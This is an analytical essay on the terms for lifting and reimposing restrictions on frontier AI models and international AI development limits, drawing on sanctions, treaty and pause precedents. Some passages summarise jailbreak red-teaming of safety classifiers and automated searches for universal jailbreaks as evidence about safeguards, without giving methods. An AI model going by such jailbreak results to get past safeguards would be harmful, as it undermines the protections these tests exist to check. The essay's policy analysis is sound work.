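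Returning access in stages can also persuade a developer that doesn't trust the authority to make repairs. Suppose full access is worth $100 million to the developer and requires two repairs costing $30 million each. The developer thinks there is an even chance that the authority will keep its word, and otherwise expects nothing. If it had to finish both repairs first, it would spend $60 million for an expected $50 million, so it would refuse. If the authority restores half the access after the first repair, the developer risks only $30 million to learn whether the authority keeps its word. It then has an even chance of gaining $40 million or losing $30 million, an expected gain of $5 million. This works less well if the authority might reward the first repair and then stall on the second.

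### GPT-5.6 Sol's thirteen days

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, to about 20 partners, after the administration asked for a staggered release. OpenAI was the first American company to launch a frontier model under a government-managed access list, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer" and that accepting this was the quickest way to a wide release.

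The limit lasted 13 days, and the public got Sol on 9 July. Before the release, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The process was quick, but outsiders can't judge whether it was understandable and fair without knowing what officials asked for.

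The two sides disagree about whether the government lifted a restriction at all. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. If that is right, there was no restriction, so there was no exit condition to publish and no refusal to challenge. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview was limited at the government's request and objects to making such a process "the long-term default". A rival's best models were switched off by order at the time, so OpenAI probably didn't feel free to refuse.

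OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. A trial with twenty vetted partners can test the second quite well, but it is a poor test of misuse, because officials would hardly have approved partners who seemed likely to attack anyone. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and CAISI could have tested the model before any customers had access, so the stage mostly gave the government more time.

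The release of GPT-6 Astra in September went faster. OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced general availability five days later. Astra was more dangerous than Sol. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers and made the rest generally available. Staging by capability seems better than staging by customer here, since most people who want to write a report or design a web page don't need those cybersecurity capabilities.

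### Favoured users and permanent stages

Early access can be a large advantage. A bank with Mythos 5 can look for flaws in its own software weeks before a bank without it. When Commerce cleared the model for selected US institutions in June, foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access, according to Semafor. Some preference is defensible, because a company that runs a power grid should patch its systems before a games studio does. But a list of approved institutions doesn't show whether officials chose them for that reason.

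Such lists also give officials power over companies that have done nothing wrong. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos users "at any time", according to Axios. Three weeks later CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House would decide which companies could use new frontier models early. One of its two sources said this would happen through Gold Eagle, a new programme for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official again said such decisions belong to the companies. If CNBC's sources are right, a bank that wants the next model has reason not to annoy the government. Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks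 early access*.

A temporary stage can also become permanent. On 30 June Lutnick announced that exports of Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Yet Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations could use the model, and ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Anthropic was still working with the government to broaden access. The limited access was partly Anthropic's choice, since it had always meant Mythos 5 for selected partners. But if the company now wanted to add a French hospital and officials objected informally, it would have no order to challenge.

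Delay has another drawback when competitors face no such limits. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and CNBC judged that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that other countries "won't play by our rules". He had a commercial strategy in mind, but the point also applies to safety, because staged access limits harm only while attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

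The agency could avoid most of these problems by publishing who qualifies for each stage and when each stage ends. For example, any water company that passes a security check might get access to Heron 2 for the first four weeks, and any verified business for the next four. Access would then open to everyone unless the agency had described a fault in writing. Some tasks, such as writing exploits, may never be safe to open to everyone. For those tasks, the agency should call the limit a lasting capability restriction and defend it as one.

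### Steps and relief in the Iran nuclear deal

Governments tried a much more formal sequence with Iran. Under an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and began diluting part of its stock. The other governments released $4.2 billion of frozen Iranian money in eight instalments over six months. Two instalments depended on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirming the dilution. Either side could have stopped after any instalment without losing much.

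Under the full deal of July 2015, which Iran made with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran would get the main sanctions relief only after it had done most of the initial work. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the required steps. The UN and the EU lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions the same day, and the United States suspended many of its own. This should have raised the value of later promises, because Iran had acted first and the other governments had kept their side within hours. However, the relief was worth less than Iran had hoped because banks were cautious.

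The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. President Trump objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. These were serious objections to the deal, but Iran could not have met them by complying with it. US sanctions returned in two batches, after 90 and 180 days. The French company Total abandoned a large gas project it had signed up to a year earlier.

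The US withdrawal from the deal probably did more damage to the credibility of later American promises than any other event in the sequence. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. When diplomats tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and the Biden administration could not give one. Iran already believed the US would impose sanctions, and needed to know whether concessions would end them. The withdrawal gave it reason to doubt that they would, even if it also made US threats more believable, as an American official could argue.

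### Snapback in 2025

The UN sanctions could return through a separate process. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Because any permanent member could veto that vote, one permanent member in the deal could restore the sanctions, and Russia or China could not block them. The United States tried this in August 2020, but most Council members answered that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Their refusal gave Iran's relief some protection from a government that had stopped keeping its own commitments.

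Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The Europeans offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its stock and resumed talks with Washington. The two sides did not agree, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China called this unlawful.

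This was a far better way to withdraw relief than the one used in 2018. The Europeans cited a large breach, used a procedure that Iran had known about for ten years, and gave a month's notice. Another country could reasonably conclude that under such a procedure it would keep its relief as long as it complied. Iran drew a different lesson, since it regarded its own breaches as a response to the American withdrawal. It had agreed with the IAEA in early September on how to resume inspections, but after the sanctions returned it said the agreement no longer applied.

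The snapback power was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans would have lost it had they waited much longer. A fixed expiry date eventually protects the target, but it also pressures the authority to act just before that date. An AI regulator could instead narrow its grounds for reimposing restrictions over time. After a year without a breach, for example, only a severe fault might justify reimposing them.

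### "Should circumstances change"

The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June 2026, which cleared Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has no such procedure. As Spencer Fane quotes it, the letter lets the department reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", and Anthropic controls only the second of these conditions.

Even that control is incomplete. Anthropic can make sure it reports malicious activity, but it also promised to detect and address security risks proactively, and an official could treat any jailbreak an outsider finds first as a failure to do so. Lutnick seemed satisfied in September, when Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quoted him as saying, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." But being on the right side describes a relationship with the administration, and another official could decide it had soured without pointing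 to a broken promise.

A change in circumstances could be almost anything. The wording would cover a foreign intelligence service using Fable 5 to break into power companies, which most people would accept as a reason to act, but it would also cover a new Secretary, a trade negotiation, or another quarrel with Anthropic's chief executive. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had already reserved the right to act on changed circumstances alone, so the final letter added a ground about commitments without narrowing the existing one.

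The clause probably adds little legal power, because Commerce could have sent another "is informed" letter without it. Officials had handled an unfamiliar fault in 18 days and were right to admit they might have made a mistake. They could have done that by reserving the right to act only on new evidence of a serious security risk, which would have excluded the trade negotiation and the quarrel as grounds.

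### Why officials and developers value reversal differently

An official who can reverse a decision quickly needs less certainty before making it. Suppose a repair to a model has a 10 percent chance of failing unnoticed, a failure would cause $100 million of damage each month the model stays on sale, and lifting the restriction is otherwise worth $50 million. If the agency can reimpose the restriction within a month, the expected damage is $10 million, so it should lift the restriction. The expected damage rises to $60 million if reimposition takes six months of hearings, and the agency should then wait.

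Suppose a return to the market is worth $20 million a year to the developer for five years, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that at the start of each year there is a 30 percent chance that the authority reimposes the restriction permanently, for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct.

| Year | Chance the model is still on sale | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $14.0 million |
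| 2 | 49% | $9.8 million |
| 3 | 34% | $6.9 million |
| 4 | 24% | $4.8 million |
| 5 | 17% | $3.4 million |

The return is now worth about $39 million. The repair, which was worth $80 million in the earlier example with a reliable promise, is now worth about $31 million (80 percent of $39 million), so the developer would refuse to spend $40 million on it.

This example fits a bar on a developer better than the suspension of a model. If a model's revenue halves every four months, the same risk spread evenly over the year lowers the model's value by only about 15 percent, because most of the money arrives before the authority is likely to act. The risk may still deter customers. A hospital that plans to build its records system around the model for three years would be sensible to buy something else, because it faces a 66 percent chance of losing the model in that time.

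Officials need to be able to withdraw access quickly, and developers and customers need to know what could lead them to do so. Letting an agency suspend a model within an hour, but only for a few named reasons, would serve both needs. The agency would keep nearly all the safety benefit of being able to withdraw access easily, and would mainly lose the ability to suspend models for purposes other than safety.

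### Designing the way back

The agency could publish a schedule like this one when it lets Heron 2 return.

| Finding | Response | Chance to cure |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak that gives attackers modest help | The developer fixes it while access continues | 15 working days |
| A severe jailbreak, with no sign of misuse | Only approved users keep the affected capability if the developer misses the deadline | 3 working days |
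| Attackers are using a severe jailbreak | The agency suspends the affected capability at once, or the whole model if it can't separate the two | None beforehand; a decision within 5 working days of a repair |
| The developer hid an incident | The developer pays a suspended fine and accepts a monitor | A chance to reply, but not to undo the breach |

Listing the triggers for withdrawing access removes most of the risk of arbitrary withdrawal. The agency can't foresee every danger, so it may also want a ground for withdrawal that covers dangers the list misses. It could limit that ground to new evidence of serious harm, which would exclude a trade dispute, and let any order based on it lapse after 30 days unless an independent reviewer agrees.

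Officials may hesitate to suspend a model completely over a moderate fault because a total suspension is so disruptive. Graded responses give them a milder option and spare users who have nothing to do with the problem. For example, if attackers can misuse only Heron 2's knowledge of water-plant controllers, an accountant should still be able to use the model.

Giving a developer time to cure faults can restore much of the value lost in the five-year example. Suppose the 30 percent yearly risk comes from new jailbreaks, and the developer can fix four out of five before the deadline. The risk of reimposition falls to 6 percent a year, and the return of access is worth about $83 million again. Attackers can use a jailbreak during the cure period, so the schedule allows none once an attack has begun. The agency should also count repeated faults, or a developer might release careless versions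 and rely on the grace period every time.

A suspended penalty, like the money ZTE placed in escrow, costs a developer nothing unless it breaks its promises. If it does, it pays the penalty, but its customers keep the model. Such a penalty suits concealment and missed reports but not a live hazard, because a fine leaves the dangerous model on sale. The amount also has to exceed what the developer could gain by hiding the problem, or the developer will accept the penalty and hide it anyway.

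Customers need their own notice because they can't prevent or foresee a breach. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the June order, while companies trading with Iran had at least 90 days to wind down in 2018. Resolution 2231 also protected some existing contracts from the retroactive effect of snapback. An agency can't wait 90 days while attackers use a jailbreak, but it could let ordinary requests go to an older model while customers move. It could also give longer notice when it acts because a developer broke a promise to report.

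Contracts can cover part of the gap. Spencer Fane points out that the credits customers usually get for an outage are inadequate for an 18-day suspension, which is still too short to give them a clear right to leave. The firm advises customers to ask suppliers for prompt warning of any threatened export order, lower fees during a suspension, and help moving to another model. A supplier can only pass on a warning it has received, so the agency should tell the developer at the outset which findings it may share and how soon.

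## How would an international limit on AI development end?

When an agency suspends a model, the developer can fix it and ask the agency to lift the suspension. Under an international limit on AI development, no company could get the restrictions lifted through its own efforts alone, because the danger would also depend on what other companies might build.

If lifting a limit would benefit every AI company, each has less reason to do the necessary safety work itself. Suppose ten companies would each gain $6 billion from the end of a limit, and a $1 billion safety project would raise the chance of ending it by five percentage points. The project is worth $3 billion to the ten together but only $300 million to each, so none of them would pay for it alone. The companies would have to share the cost, or governments would have to fund the work.

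The parties judging whether it is safe to end an international limit would also have more at stake than a national regulator, which doesn't sell AI models. They would include the governments whose companies and armed forces stand to gain most when the limit ends. Countries that are behind might want the limit to continue while they catch up.

### Four tests and seven conditions

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model. When what Finke calls a "relaxation condition" is met, the cap rises, probably in several steps. A "termination condition" ends the agreement altogether. Under this agreement, no member can switch off another's chips, so the main consequence of cheating is a damaged reputation.

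The paper judges each possible condition by four tests. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy only its wording or opponents of AI try to keep the limit in place. Verifiability is whether members can tell that the condition has been met, using evidence they all trust. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

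| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to build AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
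| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If members set no condition for ending the limit, it lasts until they all agree to end it. A global project would let members build frontier AI together under supervision while everyone else stayed under the limit. Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with, for example, more cyberattacks or sudden job losses. Members could also impose the limit first and decide afterwards what should end it.

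### Do the grades hold up?

Finke doesn't add up the grades, but if they are added, the result depends heavily on a few of them. Scoring high as three, medium as two and low as one, and weighting the four tests from four down to one in Finke's order, gives preparedness 23 out of a possible 30 and the absence of incidents 21, the second-highest score.

The second score looks too high. A few years without incidents under a cap mostly show that capped models are safe, which is weak evidence about the larger models developers would build next. Finke raises this objection and adds that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. It can also be unclear whether an AI system or its user was responsible for a harm, so verifiability is medium rather than high. With low accuracy as well, the condition drops to 15 points and last place.

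Preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, although no one has written the condition yet. Finke sketches several versions. A council of experts might estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the limit. Researchers might prove mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements, or explain all of a capable model's outputs in concepts people can understand. Well-paid testers might also try and fail to get harmful output from such a model.

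These versions should not receive the same grade. For the last version, Finke describes tests of Anthropic's safety classifiers in which nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions in about 3,000 hours. In the public challenge on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several people did so within five days. A council that had raised the cap after the first result would have had reason to reconsider after the second.

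Finke recommends deferring the condition, the option that has no grades for accuracy and verifiability. Deferring is reasonable when nobody yet knows how to write a good condition. But until somebody writes one, the proposal can't be judged on those two tests, which are the ones most concerned with safety.

### What existing treaties say about ending

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties sets criteria that would end the whole treaty once its members met them. They mostly state how long the treaty lasts and how a member may leave. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", and the state itself decides whether this has happened.

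The finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because most of these treaties restrict things that their members hope to give up for good. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which Finke did not survey, is a closer precedent for a temporary limit on AI. One set of restrictions was due to end when the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, or after eight years at the latest. When the eight years ended in October 2023, Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and the European governments kept their sanctions.

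Some of the paper's treaty history is wrong. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice for withdrawal, not the six months the paper gives. The paper also states that Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 at the end of a 24-year period. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, less than 15 years after it was signed.

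Finke cites the naval treaty's relative success as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI. Yet the naval treaty let any member end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan did so.

An AI agreement should require a country that suspends its notice of withdrawal to begin the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left this unclear. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice, a claim many governments never accepted.

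### Five years, then perhaps two more

Under Finke's proposal, members would create an organisation at the start and give it five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society, and the members would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If extraordinary events gave a member reason to leave, it could do so on four months' notice.

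This gives governments a deadline, and letting members approve the conditions stops the new organisation from imposing ones that are far too strict or too lax. But it also gives a government that wants the limit to end a reason to reject every proposal, because the limit expires if the members agree on nothing, whether or not AI has become safer.

An extension could be hard to get. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each independently had a 98 percent chance of agreeing to an extension, all 33 would agree only about half the time. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could approve the next phase, which would help. But the United States and China would surely both be in that subset, and either could still let the limit expire.

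The four-month notice period is meant to guard against a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the leading members. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider was ready. The notice period gives much less protection against a member that leaves, because a cap on training doesn't stop members from owning data centres. A departing member could begin a very large training run on the day its notice expired.

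A fixed cap would also become looser over time. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even if nobody used more computing power. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve as much as one 243 times larger at the start. Progress might be slower under a limit, but members would need the power to lower the cap as well as raise it, because the original cap might not stay safe.

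### Rival conditions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, has drafted a treaty that covers dangerous research as well as large training runs. Covering research addresses part of the problem of improving algorithms. According to Finke, the treaty's conditions for ending the limit include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". Requiring several conditions together guards against a mistake about any one of them. It also gives each large country several ways to prevent the limit from ending, especially by refusing to join the global project, which could not go ahead without that country.

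The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that such AI could be developed safely and controllably.

Public support for a technology doesn't depend only on how dangerous it is. People might reasonably refuse a safe technology that would take their jobs, and they might welcome an unsafe one that promised to cure cancer. Requiring both conditions therefore makes sense if the purpose is consent as well as safety. A treaty would still have to settle whose consent counts. The statement doesn't specify what should happen if, for example, 70 percent of Indians were in favour and 60 percent of Americans were against.

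The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause of no fixed length. In its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the pause ends when there is broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely. The same page suggests resuming when "provably safe AI becomes possible". The second standard is much stricter. Scientists agree that vaccines are safe enough to use without a mathematical proof, and Finke notes that many AI developers treat provable safety as intractable. If those developers are right, a pause that might end in ten years under the first standard would never end under the second.

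A requirement for expert consensus can be manipulated through the choice of experts. If a treaty requires 80 percent of a panel to agree before development resumes, a government that wants to resume needs only to fill a few more seats with researchers who already think AI is safe. The treaty's members could reduce this risk by naming the panel before anyone knows what the evidence will show, and by letting each side reject some nominees.

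### Is a pause without an end a ban?

Some people think that certain systems should never be built, so they deliberately leave out an exit condition. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre for this view. Similarly, the Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration because its members don't expect germ warfare to become acceptable.

Others support a temporary pause but worry that it could become permanent. PauseAI takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that fear of AI could grow until all development became taboo. Humanity would then lose the benefits of AI, possibly including protection against other catastrophes. PauseAI responds by stating clearly when development should resume, but its stricter condition may never be met, so this response does not fully answer the objection.

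A pause with no realistic end is a ban in practice, and its supporters ought to defend it as one. The label affects how companies behave. A company that expects to resume development has a reason to keep its safety researchers and help meet the condition for lifting the pause. If it expects never to resume, its best options are to move into other products, lobby for repeal, or cheat.

An agreement without an exit condition can still end. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets members terminate any treaty if they all consent. Under narrow conditions, it also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a non-member's progress towards more advanced AI might qualify. These rules make a ban less permanent, but they don't specify what safety work would end it.

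If a limit ends on a fixed date, developers can prepare for it. During a five-year limit, they could buy chips and design models, then start training everything at once when it ended. PauseAI assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years if work on hardware continues, so the same money would buy four times as much computing power after five years. Raising the cap in small steps would let members check for problems after each step.

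### What developers have proposed

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. No lab did, which Lawfare attributes to the labs' lack of confidence that others would follow.

Later that year, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a more specific arrangement. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models too. The first developer investigates and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once certain safety thresholds are met.

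The paper does not specify the thresholds, but it suggests that to resume, a developer should have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the pause. Otherwise, the developer could keep retaking the same test until it passed by luck.

The scheme has four versions, which differ most in who decides when to resume. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. If developers sign a contract, they decide together. In the other two versions, the decision is made by an auditor they all use or by a regulator with legal authority. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor best balances what would be good for society with what is feasible.

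An auditor might also reduce the legal risk. Rivals that agree among themselves to stop developing products may breach antitrust law, but the paper suggests that separate agreements with a third party might avoid this. Companies would still have conflicting commercial interests, since one whose model passed would want to resume quickly, while one that had fallen behind might welcome a pause.

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, eight days before the US government suspended the company's two models. It warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors without human help. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that a credible pause would need terms stating what would start it, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic expected that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same,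 but it did not propose what should start or end a pause, or who should decide.

In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, asked what safety research would have to achieve during such a pause and who would verify it. Without answers, he argued, a pause "is merely a deferral". He also noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing days earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported suspicions that the company was stirring up hype, and recalled David Sacks's earlier accusation, which Anthropic rejects, that it used safety to burden its rivals.

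Hahn's criticism that the condition is missing is fair. But if Anthropic had written one, critics could reasonably have objected that a company was setting the terms for its competitors. A developer can more usefully supply drafts for others to judge, and Finke encourages companies to turn their existing requirements for releasing models into conditions that a treaty could use.

### Company promises to pause

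According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to be committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under this commitment, made in the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, a pause would end when the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic could meet that condition without anyone else's cooperation.

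Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. It explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build (Anthropic, 2026). It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Nolan.

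Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but the company could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. The change therefore hurts the credibility of later promises, even if the new policy is better. A government negotiating a worldwide pause would be unwise to rely on voluntary commitments that a company can rewrite when they become hard to keep.

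Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival can thus end the delay by catching up, which would leave two dangerous models instead of one. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

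On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay of its latest model to improve safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This costly delay is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model on its own. But Anthropic decides what progress is satisfactory, and the quoted announcement specifies no test result that would lead to the model's release.

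In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He wants laws that slow it down instead. Johnson reports that Amodei would prefer to block training and deployment until developers have matching safeguards, and that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Each pause would end once developers had those safeguards, which gives them a reason to build them. These rules would bind only American companies unless other countries passed similar laws.

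### The pauses on gain-of-function research

The United States has twice paused a dangerous kind of research before deciding how to regulate it, much as Finke recommends for AI. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, after a risk assessment and advice from a board of outside experts.

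The process took just over three years. The board reported in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause that December, when its parent department adopted a system for reviewing proposed experiments. The government met the condition for ending the pause, but that condition required only a procedure for judging dangerous experiments, not knowledge of how to do them safely.

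Critics complained that the procedure's reviews were secret and covered too few projects, and the government wrote a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The suspension would last "at least until" his science office had replaced the policy, which he gave it 120 days to do. The office missed the deadline, so under that wording the suspension remained in place.

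Under Finke's proposal, by contrast, the limit would end after five years if members had not agreed on conditions or an extension. An overdue policy on virus experiments means some lost research, but ending a limit on AI because a committee was late could be much worse. The American pauses were also far simpler than an AI agreement would be, because one government imposed them, controlled the money, and could end them without asking anyone else. Even so, the first led to a three-year delay and the second to a missed deadline.

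### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the member governments of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The decision also required the commission to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to "consider modification" of the ban.

The commission did assess several stocks, and its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales countries could catch without endangering the stocks. When members declined to adopt the method in 1993, the chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The members accepted it in principle a year later but wanted an inspection system before any hunting resumed. Talks on that system eventually collapsed, and the ban is still in force.

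The whaling ban's wording had promised only that members would consider a change. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes, so once more than a quarter of the members opposed commercial whaling on principle, no scientific finding could end the ban. Japan's last major attempt to end it, in September 2018, failed by 27 votes to 41.

Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways to do so while the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling remained in place. Norway had formally objected to the ban, so it was not bound by it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation that let it hunt. Japan killed whales under research permits, and in 2014 it lost a case about its Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice. It left the commission in June 2019 and began commercial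 whaling the next day.

Opponents of whaling can fairly call the ban on commercial whaling a success. Some species have recovered strongly, and the countries that still hunt commercially kill far fewer whales than the industry did before the ban. A few countries' departures did limited damage because each country could catch only so many whales. A limit on AI could not survive losing unhappy members in this way, because a single country that left could build the system that the others had given up.

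Choosing a default is therefore harder for AI than it was for whaling. If the limit continues until a large majority votes to end it, a minority can keep it after the danger has passed, and countries that lose patience will leave the agreement. If the limit ends unless every government renews it, as it might under Finke's plan, one government can end it while the danger remains.

Members could set different rules for raising the cap and for ending the limit. An independent technical body could recommend a small increase in the cap, which would take effect unless, say, a third of the members objected within 60 days and gave reasons. Ending the limit would require members to vote for it. Governments that wanted more AI would get a higher cap as safety work succeeded, and those that feared it would have time to see the effects of each increase before the next one.
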